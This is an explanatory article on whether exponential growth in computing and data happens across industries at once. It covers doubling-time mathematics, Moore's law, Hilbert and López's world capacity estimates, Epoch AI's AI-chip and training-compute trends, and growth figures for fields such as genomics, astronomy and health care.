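# Exponential growth in computing and data across industries: simultaneous or sequential?

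## What does it mean for computing and data to grow exponentially in many industries at once?

Computing power, data storage and data traffic have grown exponentially for decades, meaning by a roughly constant percentage each year. Engineers noticed the pattern in microchips in the 1960s. Later writers found similar curves in whole computers, telecommunications and DNA sequencing, and some concluded that many fields were growing exponentially at the same time. Whether they were right depends partly on the data and partly on what "at the same time" means. The phrase can refer to the years in which the curves rise, how steeply they rise, or when the growth begins to matter.

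### Exponential growth and how it looks on a chart

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in every period. For example, an archive that holds 100 terabytes of data and grows by 26% a year will hold 126 terabytes after one year, 159 after two and 200 after three. It keeps doubling every three years, reaching 400 terabytes after six years and 800 after nine. If r is the annual growth rate, the archive holds 100 × (1 + r)^t terabytes after t years. Setting (1 + r)^T equal to 2 gives the doubling time, T = ln 2 / ln(1 + r), where ln is the natural logarithm.

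"Exponential" describes growth at a constant percentage rate, which isn't necessarily fast. *Exponential growth* (2020), an explainer from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM), illustrates this with the coronavirus in Britain. Confirmed cases rose from 47 on 29 February 2020 to 12,647 on 23 March, but the doubling time stayed near three days throughout. The imaginary archive also grows at a constant rate, 26% a year, yet it adds 100 terabytes in its first three years and 51,200 in years 28 to 30.

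On an ordinary chart, the archive's curve looks almost flat for years and then rises steeply. MathBench's *Log transform straightens out exponential growth* explains that tick marks on a logarithmic scale differ by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000) instead of the same amount. The archive's 100, 200, 400 and 800 terabytes are therefore equally spaced on this scale, and the line through them is straight. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the line bends downwards, percentage growth has slowed, even if the amount added each year is still increasing.

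Two kinds of growth rate are often confused. *How to work out doubling time* (Freiberger, 2021) distinguishes the percentage by which something grows per period from the rate λ in the continuous formula N(t) = c·e^(λt), for which the doubling time is ln 2 / λ. A λ of 0.33 a day means growth of 39% a day and a doubling time of 2.1 days, where a reader might expect three. The two rates are nearly equal when growth is slow but differ widely when it is fast. Something that grows 2.5-fold a year, or by 150%, doubles every nine months, but putting 1.5 into the continuous formula would give five and a half months.

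### What exactly is growing

Curves labelled "data" or "computing" often measure different quantities. Some show a stock, which is the amount that exists at a given date, and others show a flow, which is the amount that arrives over a period. The market research company IDC forecasts both the data created, captured and replicated each year and the installed base of storage, including how much of it is in use. For 2020, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *IDC* (2021), the company counted 64 zettabytes of new data (a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes) and 6.7 zettabytes of installed storage. Even if all that storage had been empty at the start of the year, it could have held only about a tenth of the new data. IDC expected data creation to grow by 23% a year until 2025, but that rate does not measure how fast the amount of stored data was growing.

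The computing power of AI chips can be measured as a flow, the amount sold each quarter, or as a stock, the total sold so far. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated in October 2026 that the flow had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. By its count, the flow grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI also estimated that the stock had reached about 20 million "H100-equivalents" by the end of 2025, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

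If a flow keeps growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, because recent additions outweigh older ones. At 2.5-fold a year, the last two years of sales make up 84% of everything ever sold, which is one reason Epoch AI can use records that go back only to 2022. After a slowdown like that of 2024, the stock grows faster than the flow for a while, so two analysts could correctly report different growth rates for the same chips if one measured the flow and the other the stock.

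Capacity differs from use. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World’s Technological Capacity*, define capacity as the number of devices multiplied by the performance of each. In their example, four internet subscribers are promised speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 megabits per second, so the installed capacity is 10 megabits per second. Weighted by the hours that the subscribers report spending with their devices, it averages 0.5. Weighted by the share of the time in which bits are moving, it is 0.3.

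The gap is as wide in real networks. If every internet subscription in 2007 had run at full speed all year, networks would have had to carry 13.6 zettabytes. The backbone carried about 0.07 zettabytes, or half a percent of that, not counting traffic that stayed within local networks. The gap between AI chips sold and those in operation appears much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that perhaps 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation, assuming a chip takes a quarter of a year to enter service after it is sold.

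Epoch AI calculates that, in constant dollars, Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. These are peak figures from specification sheets, and actual performance depends on software, memory and the links between chips. Across all the AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year. It grew at 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as a new generation of chips took over, so the straight line on the logarithmic chart is an average of uneven growth. Since the computing power sold has grown much faster than 49% a year, a good part of its growth must come from buyers spending more.

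Even for one set of chips, the doubling time depends on what is measured. In Epoch AI's older analysis, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, performance doubled every 2.3 years, performance per dollar every 2.1 years and performance per watt every 3.0 years.

### Where the claim comes from

Gordon Moore, then head of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, asked in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost of each one. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package, until manufacturing defects cancel the saving. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip, and that number had been doubling roughly every year. Moore saw no reason for this to change for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

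Moore based his forecast on only five data points, for the years 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The forecast held, and in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke the growth down by cause. If complexity had doubled every year since 1959, it had grown about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "circuit and device cleverness", mainly designs that wasted less of the chip's surface.

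Moore expected chips to keep getting larger and lines finer, but he thought cleverer design could add at most another factor of four, so the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. His own numbers support this, since the 640-fold growth from larger chips and finer lines alone amounts to a doubling every 1.7 years. (The Computer History Museum explains the revision somewhat differently, saying that the newer data included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips.) The physicist Carver Mead named the rule "Moore's law", and the industry adopted it as a target. The first famous exponential in computing was thus the product of three others, which grew over the same years at different rates.

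In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and futurist Kurzweil (2001) plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Moore's chips were only the latest of several technologies these machines used. Speed per dollar doubled every three years before 1950 and every year by the time he wrote, so his line curves upwards even on a logarithmic scale. The exact slope may be unreliable, because he chose famous machines, and they may well have become famous for being fast for their price.

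Kurzweil then extended the argument to computer memory, communications, the number of machines on the internet and DNA sequencing. The parallel matters to him because he expects the "Singularity", the radical transformation he forecasts, to result from the interplay of many such revolutions, not from computation alone.

The word "simultaneously" comes from a 2017 article in *Communications of the ACM*, in which the computer scientists Denning and Lewis wrote that exponential growth occurs "simultaneously at all levels of the computing ecosystem". The three levels they distinguish are chips, the complete systems built from them, and the communities that adopt those systems. They argue that each level depends on the others. A faster chip is wasted in a computer whose memory or cooling cannot keep up, or on a program whose steps must run one after another (the limit that Amdahl's law describes).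 A faster computer is wasted if nobody adopts it. Chips also depend on adoption, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years and chipmakers can pay for the next one only if the market grows. If one level failed to grow exponentially, it would hold back the other two, and the long record of exponential growth would not exist.

This is a good reason to expect the three levels to rise over the same years, but a weaker reason to expect them to rise at the same rate. Denning and Lewis report that the number of components on a chip doubles in about two years, while the speed of the fastest computers doubles in 1.3 years. Their third level is the market for computing as a whole, which can grow exponentially even if banks buy early and hospitals buy late. We would therefore need further evidence to conclude that growth at all three levels means growth in all industries.

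### Three ways to be simultaneous, three ways to be sequential

The weakest sense of "simultaneous" is parallel growth, in which several quantities grow exponentially over the same years, whatever their levels or rates. A stronger sense requires them to grow at the same rate, and the strongest requires them to reach important thresholds together. A threshold is the level at which a capacity becomes good or cheap enough for a given use.

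Exponential growth can happen in several areas at once but at different rates. *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) reports that from 1986 to 2007 the world's general-purpose computing capacity grew by 58% a year, two-way telecommunication by 28%, stored information by 23% and broadcasting by 6%. These rates correspond to doubling times of a year and a half to twelve years. When two exponentials differ in rate, the ratio between them also grows exponentially, so the ratio of computing capacity to stored information rose about 190-fold over the period.

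"Sequential" is also ambiguous. It can mean that one technology replaces another, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. It can mean that one bottleneck, the slowest necessary part of a process, follows another. Once computers are fast enough, for example, the network or the staff may limit how fast the work gets done. It can also mean that one industry follows another, so that a use of computing that is routine in the first is still years away in the second.

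Parallel growth is compatible with all of these sequences at once. In an invented example, an animation studio and a drug laboratory each start with one unit of computing and double it every year. The studio needs 8 units before it can make a film entirely by computer. The laboratory needs 1,024 before it can screen molecules by simulation.

| Year | Computing in each industry | Animation studio | Drug laboratory |
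|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 unit | Draws by hand | Tests every molecule at the bench |
| 3 | 8 units | Makes its first computer film; artists' time is now the bottleneck | No change |
| 6 | 64 units | Replaces its processors with a new type | Replaces its processors with the same new type |
| 10 | 1,024 units | Makes films in finer detail | Screens molecules by simulation; clinical trials are now the bottleneck |

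The two industries have grown over the same years and at the same rate, so they follow the same straight line on a logarithmic chart. But during that growth one type of processor has replaced another, the bottleneck has moved in both industries, and the laboratory changed its way of working seven years after the studio did.

A quantity that starts at level C and doubles every T years reaches a threshold K after T × log₂(K/C) years. If two industries have the same starting level and doubling time, the delay between them is T × log₂(K₂/K₁) years, where K₁ and K₂ are their thresholds. In the example, the thresholds differ by a factor of 128, so the delay is seven doubling times.

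Industries whose computing grows at different rates can also reach their thresholds at the same time. Suppose that the laboratory's computing doubled only every two years but its simulations needed just 32 units, while the studio, still doubling every year, needed 1,024 units for its film. Both would cross their thresholds in year ten. The timing depends on how many doublings each industry still needs and how long each doubling takes, so equal growth rates do not guarantee that industries change together. If the doubling time in the original example fell from a year to six months, the laboratory would still cross its threshold after the studio, but three and a half years later instead of seven.

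## How fast have the world's capacities to compute, store and transmit data grown?

No one directly measures the capacity of all the world's computers, disks and cables, so researchers have to estimate its growth from sales records, product specifications and surveys. Hilbert and López used more than 1,100 sources to estimate the capacity of 60 technologies from 1986 to 2007, including newspapers, vinyl records, hard disks and mobile phones. Epoch AI estimates the computing power of chips sold for AI since 2022. There is a 15-year gap between the two series, and they cover different machines.

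### An inventory of 60 technologies

Hilbert and López counted computing and storage as installed capacity, and corrected storage for compression. For communication, they counted only the bits that networks effectively transmitted (López and Hilbert, 2012, *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World's Technological Capacity*), so they also needed to know how much people used their devices. Their growth rate for telecommunication therefore reflects what people sent, unlike the rate for computing, which reflects what machines could have done.

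Better compression lets the same disk hold more content. To make the years comparable, Hilbert and López measure data in "optimally compressed" bits, the size the content would have under the best compression of 2007. Their example is one megabyte of disk space filled with video. They assume the video was uncompressed in 1986, while by 2007 the MPEG-4 format could shrink it to a sixtieth of its size. The megabyte therefore counts as 0.017 megabytes in 1986, 0.33 in 1993, 0.45 in 2000 and 1 in 2007.

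By this measure, the capacity of a disk that held only video would have grown by about 22% a year with no change to the hardware. The effect on the world total was smaller because video is the most compressible kind of content, but some of the growth in storage came from software. The computing figures include no such gain, since a better algorithm doesn't raise the number of instructions a machine performs per second.

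Statistics on compression were so scarce that Hilbert and López made estimates for only four years: 1986, 1993, 2000 and 2007. These years give three periods of growth, which they consider the minimum needed to distinguish exponential growth from linear or S-shaped growth. The annual rates they first published, in 2011, are averages over the full period from 1986 to 2007.

| Capacity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over 21 years |
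|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 58% | 1.5 years | 15,000-fold |
| Two-way telecommunication | 28% | 2.8 years | 180-fold |
| Storage | 23% | 3.3 years | 77-fold |
| Broadcasting | 6% | 11.9 years | 3.4-fold |

Broadcasting capacity grew by only about 6% a year, roughly as fast as the world economy. Computing capacity grew much faster than storage. In 1986, all the world's general-purpose computers together would have needed about 2.4 hours to perform one instruction for every stored byte, but in 2007 they would have needed less than a minute. Storage also grew faster than communication. The world could have stored less than 1% of the information it communicated in a year in 1986, and 16% in 2007.

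In 2012 Hilbert and López revised some of these figures. By their new estimates, storage grew 119-fold, from 2.6 to 309 exabytes (an exabyte is 10^18 bytes), or about 25% a year. General-purpose computing grew about 22,000-fold, or 61% a year. The revision changed both totals a good deal, but the ratio of computing to storage still rose about 185-fold, close to the earlier estimate of 190-fold.

The revised total for communication is harder to accept. Hilbert and López lowered their 2007 figure from almost 2 zettabytes in their first publication to 1.15 zettabytes. But they also report that broadcasting, which makes up nearly all of the total, grew by about 7% a year. At that rate, their 1986 figure of 432 exabytes would have grown to 1.8 zettabytes by 2007. The estimate that the world could have stored 16% of the information communicated in 2007 also fits the older total. With the revised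 total, the share would be 27%.

General-purpose computers, such as personal computers, servers, phones and games consoles, let the user choose the task. Hilbert and López also counted three kinds of chip built for particular tasks: microcontrollers in cars and appliances, digital signal processors, and graphics processing units (GPUs). The capacity of these chips grew by 86% a year, doubling every 13 months. General-purpose computers provided 41% of the world's computing capacity in 1986 and only 3% in 2007. The true share must have been lower, because the inventory leaves out other specialised chips.

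The combined capacity of both groups grew by 63% a year from 1986 to 1993, 87% a year from 1993 to 2000 and 95% a year from 2000 to 2007, calculated from the totals for the four years. Part of this acceleration came from the change in mix, because the growth rate of the sum of two exponentials rises as the faster one makes up more of the total. The specialised chips must also have grown faster towards the end than their average of 86% a year over the whole period.

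### Data created, communicated and kept

Hilbert later extended the storage estimates to 2014, when they reach 4.6 zettabytes. That is growth of 31% a year since 1986, and it implies 47% a year since 2007. However, *Information & Communication Quantity*, by Hilbert, describes these updates as extrapolations of the 1986 to 2007 estimates, so they are weaker evidence of faster growth than a new inventory would be.

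IDC's count of 6.7 zettabytes of installed storage in 2020 can't be used to extend the series. Joining the two would mean that storage grew by only 6 or 7% a year after 2014. A difference in how the two counts define storage is a much more likely explanation than a collapse in growth. Hilbert and López convert capacity into optimally compressed bits and include film, vinyl and paper, and few commercial forecasters would have a reason to do either.

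IDC's figures for new data are larger and need even more caution. IDC put new data at 64 zettabytes in 2020 and forecast growth of 23% a year, which would give about 180 zettabytes in 2025. That total is a projection made several years earlier, not a measurement of the data created in 2025. IDC also has commercial ties to the industry it measures. It published its early counts of the "digital universe" with EMC, a maker of storage systems that stood to gain if people believed the amount of data was growing rapidly.

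Other definitions give totals that differ by far more than any plausible counting error. Peter Lyman, Hal Varian and colleagues at Berkeley excluded copies and found that the world produced about four exabytes of unique information in 2000. Hilbert and López's total for storage and communication in the same year is about 1,200 exabytes, 300 times as much. Roger Bohn and James Short measured consumption instead and found that Americans alone accounted for 3.6 zettabytes in 2008, three times the revised figure for all communication worldwide in 2007.

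These totals could all be right, because they count different things. A film that a million people download is one unique work, a million transmissions and perhaps two million viewings. If people share more copies of the same films, communication grows but the amount of unique information doesn't. A growth rate for "data" is therefore of little use for deciding how many disks to buy unless it refers to data that somebody keeps.

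### AI chips since 2022

Nvidia's H100 descends from the graphics chips that dominated Hilbert and López's inventory by 2007. AI chip sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but comparing that with the 58% for general-purpose computers isn't evidence that the growth of the world's computing has sped up. AI chips are a new class of machine that started from almost nothing, and their growth doesn't show what happened to the phones, laptops and servers that people already had.

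These figures are also modelled, because chip companies don't consistently publish how many AI chips they sell. Epoch AI infers the numbers from revenue, prices, analysts' estimates and press reports. Most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two. It is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia, which reports its revenue from these chips and has disclosed how many chips it shipped from two generations. It is least confident in its estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by their peak rate of 8-bit operations, so one of Google's TPU v7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s.

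The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the first year included. Epoch AI earlier estimated growth of 3.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), which means doubling every seven months. That estimate used data from 2022 onward, so it included the 2023 surge, whereas the newer estimate of 2.5-fold a year uses data from after the surge.

Another problem with the earlier fit is that Epoch AI's data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024, so their chips enter the series all at once. Epoch AI expects this to make little difference because it believes these companies accounted for less than 10% of production at the time. But in the table it published with the fit, they supply about a quarter of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024. Some of the 3.3-fold growth therefore probably comes from adding companies that were already selling chips. The newer rate avoids this problem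 because its data include all the companies from the first year.

The evidence for a further slowdown since 2024 is weak. Epoch AI finds some signs of one, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips. By the end of July 2026, Nvidia had not recorded any revenue from its new Rubin chips. Short periods can also overstate growth. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies Google with its TPU chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, a rate that would mean 16-fold growth if it continued for a year.

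Growth in the stock of AI chips has slowed more gradually. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the stock tripled in 2025 and that additions that year were 2.7 times those in 2024. Together, these figures imply that the stock grew roughly fourfold in 2024. If the stock was 100 at the end of 2025, it was 33 a year earlier, so additions were 67 in 2025 and 25 in 2024, which leaves a stock of about 9 at the end of 2023.

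The stock grew 2.6-fold from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, down from about fourfold earlier, while growth in sales stayed between 2.5-fold and 3-fold. After sales growth slows, a stock keeps growing faster than sales for a time, and that extra growth has now almost disappeared.

Epoch AI estimates that the same chips' capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew much faster, by a factor of 4.6 in the year to mid-2026. According to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Epoch AI assumes that the model already holds 262,000 tokens (pieces of words) in memory and processes about 1,000 new ones per request, so a chip's memory matters as well as its speed at arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell chips provide about 73% of the stock's capacity by this measure but only 50% of its peak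 arithmetic.

The higher rate is less certain because it rests on modeled chip performance. When Epoch AI checked the model using Kimi K3, an open-weight language model, a GB300 chip achieved about half the calculated throughput. The rate is also likely to fall. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity increased eightfold from the H200 to the GB300 but will increase only 2.2-fold from the GB300 to the Rubin generation.

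### More money or better chips?

The quarterly figures behind Epoch AI's price-performance series show how much of the growth in computing power came from higher spending and how much from better chips. The table gives performance per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price, and computing power relative to the first quarter of 2023.

| Quarter | Spending on AI chips (2025 dollars) | Performance per dollar | Computing power bought |
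|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | $3.8 billion | 0.92 | 1 |
| Q4 2023 | $15.5 billion | 0.89 | 4 |
| Q4 2024 | $38.5 billion | 1.29 | 14 |
| Q4 2025 | $60.1 billion | 2.32 | 40 |

All of the growth in 2023 came from spending, which quadrupled in three quarters while performance per dollar fell slightly. Over the following year, spending grew 2.5-fold and performance per dollar rose by 44%, though the new companies in the data somewhat inflate the increase in spending. In 2025, better chips contributed more than spending did, as performance per dollar rose by 80% and spending by 56%.

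Computing power has grown steadily since 2024, but the cause of that growth has changed. Growth in spending has been slowing, and the arrival of Blackwell chips made up for it. If spending kept growing by 56% a year but performance per dollar grew only at its average rate of 49%, the computing power sold would grow 2.3-fold a year. Extra money also can't always buy extra chips at once. Epoch AI found that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than the supply of processors themselves, limited the production of AI chips in 2025.

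The average of 49% is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, because the series covers only 12 quarters and one large jump. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because it also includes the flat stretch in between, when a dollar bought less than it had at the start.

The average also depends on who is buying. At the end of 2025, the average dollar bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second (operations multiplied by the number of bits in each), while a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 3.6 × 10^12. Google gets its chips at close to the cost of production, whereas Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. If Google's share of purchases rose, average performance per dollar would rise even if no chip became faster or cheaper.

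### Training runs

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, has grown faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020 (90% interval of four to six), doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a total increase of about 10,000-fold among the five largest models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites a similar rate, four to five times a year, for the wider group of notable AI models since 2010.

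Training compute has stayed closer to its earlier exponential trend than any other AI series, as far as outsiders can tell. Leading companies have become more secretive, and Epoch AI has only limited data on their models after early 2025. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations.

Spending accounts for most of this growth too. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year. Combined with the 49% improvement in performance per dollar, this gives growth of 5.2-fold a year, close to the observed rate. The agreement may be partly coincidental, since the 49% applies only to the years since 2023.

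Training runs can grow faster than the stock of chips as long as the leading companies take a larger share of it. OpenAI is the best-documented case because it has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which grew about threefold a year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew fourfold a year over the same period, from roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents to 400,000 and then 1.7 million. It derived this estimate from the power figures by assuming which chips OpenAI used and allowing for newer chips doing more computation per watt.

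Computing is also becoming concentrated in individual data centres. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the total capacity of chips sold per quarter has doubled every nine months.

AI companies cannot increase their share of the world's computing power indefinitely. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15% of the world's working AI chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20%. In a scenario from Epoch AI, the two start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, their computing power could grow hardly any faster than the world's stock, so fivefold growth in training compute would require chip production to grow much faster or each company to use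 a larger part of its chips for each training run.

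## In which industries have computing and data grown exponentially?

World totals don't show which industries supplied the growth, so supporting the claim that many are growing together requires a metric, a period and a rate for each industry. DNA sequencing is a good place to start because its records are unusually detailed and people often cite it as the exponential that outpaced Moore's law.

### DNA sequencing

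The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked costs since 2001 at the sequencing centres it funds. According to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, a copy of the institute's figures, sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001 and about $500 in 2022. The cost fell 190,000-fold, halving every 14 months on average. Halving every two years, as in Moore's law, would have reduced it only about 1,300-fold over the same period. DataHub gives this last figure as 100-fold, which is an arithmetic error.

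The cost of sequencing a genome fell unevenly. From January 2008, the data are for "second-generation" machines, which read huge numbers of short fragments at once, instead of Sanger sequencing, the method used for the first human genome. During that year the cost fell from about $3 million to about $750,000. By 2015 it was around $1,000, according to Stephens, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Big Data*. This implies that the cost halved roughly every nine months after 2008. It then took about seven years to halve again.

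NHGRI's cost per genome is a calculated figure, not the price of an actual genome. The institute multiplies the cost of reading a million bases (a megabase) by 3,000, the size of a human genome in megabases, and then by the number of times a machine must read each base to give a reliable result. Sanger machines produced long reads and needed six passes, while the short-read machines needed 30. A genome therefore took 18,000 megabases of sequencing before the switch and up to 90,000 after it, so the cost per megabase fell by a factor up to five times larger than the cost per genome did. The figures include labour, chemicals, overheads and instruments written off over three years, but leave out most of the data analysis. Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* notes that the underlying data are not adjusted for inflation, and its series stops in 2022.

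Later prices come from manufacturers. Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a $60 genome in October 2026. Compared with NHGRI's last figure, that price would mean the cost has halved about every 17 months since 2022. But the company ties its price to a new set of consumables, whereas NHGRI also counts staff, machines and overheads, so an unknown part of the apparent fall comes from counting fewer costs.

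Cheaper sequencing should produce more data, and the public archives give a rough idea of how much. GenBank, the American archive of assembled sequences, grew by 30% a year between May 2021, when it held 14.03 trillion bases (NCBI's *GenBank release 243.0*, 2021), and August 2023, when it held 25.10 trillion (NCBI's *GenBank release 257.0*, 2023). NCBI's *Now Available: GenBank Release 274.0* (2026) gives a total of 60.07 trillion for October 2026, but this repeats the August total in NCBI's *GenBank Release 273.0 is Available!* (2026). The four components listed for October add up to 65.4 trillion, a growth rate of 35% a year since August 2023. *Essential nucleic acid omics* reports a doubling about every two years from 2013 to 2024, so GenBank has grown exponentially for more than a decade.

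Archives of raw reads, the fragments that sequencing machines output, are more than a thousand times larger, but their growth has slowed. jefftk (2023), in *Growth of Publicly Available Genetic Sequencing Data*, queried the Sequence Read Archive, which American, European and Japanese institutes run together. The archive had grown linearly, not exponentially, over the previous five years, adding a steady 12 petabases (12 × 10^15 bases) a year.

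The European Nucleotide Archive exchanges data with its American counterpart. In *Efficient and accurate search in petabase-scale sequence repositories*, Karasikov, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) report that deposits in the European archive have slowed and that its total now doubles about every 45 months, growing 20% a year. The total reached 108 petabases in January 2025, of which 67 were public.

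Limited storage may be part of the reason. *The European Bioinformatics Institute in 2016* warned that the institute's storage capacity was growing linearly while sequence data grew exponentially. But the volume of sequencing data was still growing rapidly in June 2026, which led NCBI to announce new standards for submissions to the Sequence Read Archive.

China's archive is growing much faster. It grew from 59.98 petabytes in December 2024 (*The GSA Family in 2025*) to 83.09 petabytes in August 2025 (*Database resources of the National Genomics Data Center*), a rate of 63% a year. The actual rate may be slightly higher, because the earlier total includes two small databases that the later one leaves out. The raw reads that Karasikov and colleagues processed took up about half a byte per base when compressed. At that size, the European archive's 108 petabases would fill very roughly 56 petabytes,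 about as much as the Chinese archive held at the time. Some of the slowdown in the older archives may be because researchers in China now deposit their data at home.

A 2015 forecast of DNA sequencing by Stephens and colleagues shows how badly extrapolating from fast growth can mislead. They estimated that the amount of sequence data produced had doubled every seven months over the previous decade, and that the world's machines could sequence at least 35 petabases a year. If the doubling continued, output would approach a zettabase (10^21 bases) a year by 2025. Nobody measures the world's output, but the forecast must have been far too high. Ultima Genomics says its largest 2026 machine can sequence 60,000 human genomes a year at 30 passes each, or about 5.4 petabases. Producing a zettabase a year would take about 185,000 of these machines, and in 2015 the whole world had about 2,500 high-throughput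 sequencers. The slowest growth that Stephens and colleagues considered, a doubling every 18 months, leads to a far more plausible 3.5 exabases or so a year, which would take about 660 machines.

### Telescopes, colliders and electrodes

In astronomy, data growth speeds up when a new telescope is built. Each survey adds roughly the same amount of data every clear night until it ends, so no single telescope's archive grows exponentially. *Big Data Collection in Large-Scale Wireless Sensor Networks* lists 40 terabytes for the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, which began in 2000, and more than 200 petabytes expected for the Large Synoptic Survey Telescope. That telescope is now the Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images in June 2025. The 5,000-fold increase between the two surveys is equivalent to a doubling every two years from the start of the first to the first images of the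 second.

The result also depends on the choice of telescopes. The same list gives 20 petabytes for the Green Bank Telescope, a radio telescope that opened at about the same time as the Sloan survey. Rubin's expected data are only ten times that amount, which would mean a doubling every seven or eight years.

Data in particle physics has also grown in steps. CERN, the European laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider, announced in February 2013 that its tape archive had passed 100 petabytes, and in mid-2017 that it had passed 200. That is average growth of 17% a year, but the collider was shut for repairs for about the first two years, so most of the increase came after it restarted. CERN scheduled another long shutdown from mid-2026 to 2030, during which the collider would produce no new collision data. It is then to run with much more intense beams, which would produce data faster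 than before.

*Genomics and data science* finds that earth science holds considerably more data than genomics but that genomics is growing faster, so their ranking depends on whether the measure is the amount of data or its growth rate.

For neuroscience, *Sharing big biomedical data* plots neuroimaging and genomics data as growing exponentially, faster than Moore's law. The plot is somewhat suspect because its caption also predicts more than a million whole human genomes by 2015. Stephens and colleagues counted about 250,000 that year, including those still in progress, and many covered only the small part of the genome that codes for proteins. A better-defined measure is the number of neurons that researchers can record at once. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that this number had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. That is exponential growth of 10% a year,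 much slower than the growth of computing.

### Oil, online video and health care

Oil companies send sound waves into the ground and use supercomputers to turn the echoes into images of the rock. The Italian company Eni is a useful example because its machines appear in the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Its fastest machine reached 12 petaflops (12 × 10^15 calculations a second) in 2018, 35 in 2020 and 478 in 2024. This is average growth of 77% a year, but Eni's computing power rose only when it bought a new machine. A company that publicises its supercomputers is also probably not typical of the industry.

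Stephens and colleagues give 2015 figures for online video and social media, with projections to 2025. People uploaded 300 hours of video to YouTube every minute in 2015, and the projected 1,000 to 1,700 hours by 2025 would mean growth of 13 to 19% a year. Twitter users sent 500 million messages a day, and that number was already starting to level off.

The most popular figures for health care data are 153 exabytes in 2013 and a projected 2,314 exabytes in 2020, which would mean growth of 47% a year. *The Challenges of Diagnostic Imaging in the Era of Big Data* credits them to a 2017 Stanford Medicine report, which took them from research that IDC did for the storage company EMC.

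An even more popular claim is that health care generates about 30% of the world's data. Articles usually credit it to the investment bank RBC Capital Markets, but there is no published count behind it. It also conflicts with the other popular figure, 2,314 exabytes of health care data in 2020, which would be less than 4% of the 64 zettabytes that IDC counted worldwide that year. A 30% share would be 19 zettabytes, eight times as much.

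| Field | Metric | Period | Average growth per year | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics | Cost of sequencing a genome | 2001–2022 | −44% (halves in 1.2 years) | Only manufacturers' claims |
| Genomics | Assembled sequences in GenBank | 2021–2026 | 33% (doubles in 2.4 years) | Still exponential |
| Genomics | Raw reads, European archive | Rate reported in 2025 | 20% (3.8 years) | Growing, more slowly than before |
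| Genomics | Raw reads, Chinese archive | December 2024–August 2025 | 63% (1.4 years) | Growing fast |
| Astronomy | Size of a whole survey | Sloan to Rubin | No steady rate; 5,000-fold step | Rubin released first images in 2025 |
| Particle physics | CERN's tape archive | 2013–2017 | 17% (4.4 years) | Long shutdown scheduled from mid-2026 |
| Earth observation | Archive volume | Compared in 2019 | Slower than genomics | No comparable figure |
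| Neuroscience | Neurons recorded at once | 1950s–2011 | 10% (7 years) | No comparable figure |
| Oil exploration | Eni's fastest supercomputer | 2018–2024 | 77% (1.2 years) | No comparable figure |
| Online video | Hours uploaded to YouTube | 2015–2025, projected | 13–19% (4 to 6 years) | Projection only |
| Health care | Data produced | 2013–2020, projected | 47% (1.8 years) | Projection only |

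The measured series support parallel growth, but at different rates. Doubling times range from a little over a year to seven years, and only GenBank has a long record, recent data and a fairly steady growth rate.

### What the extra computing bought

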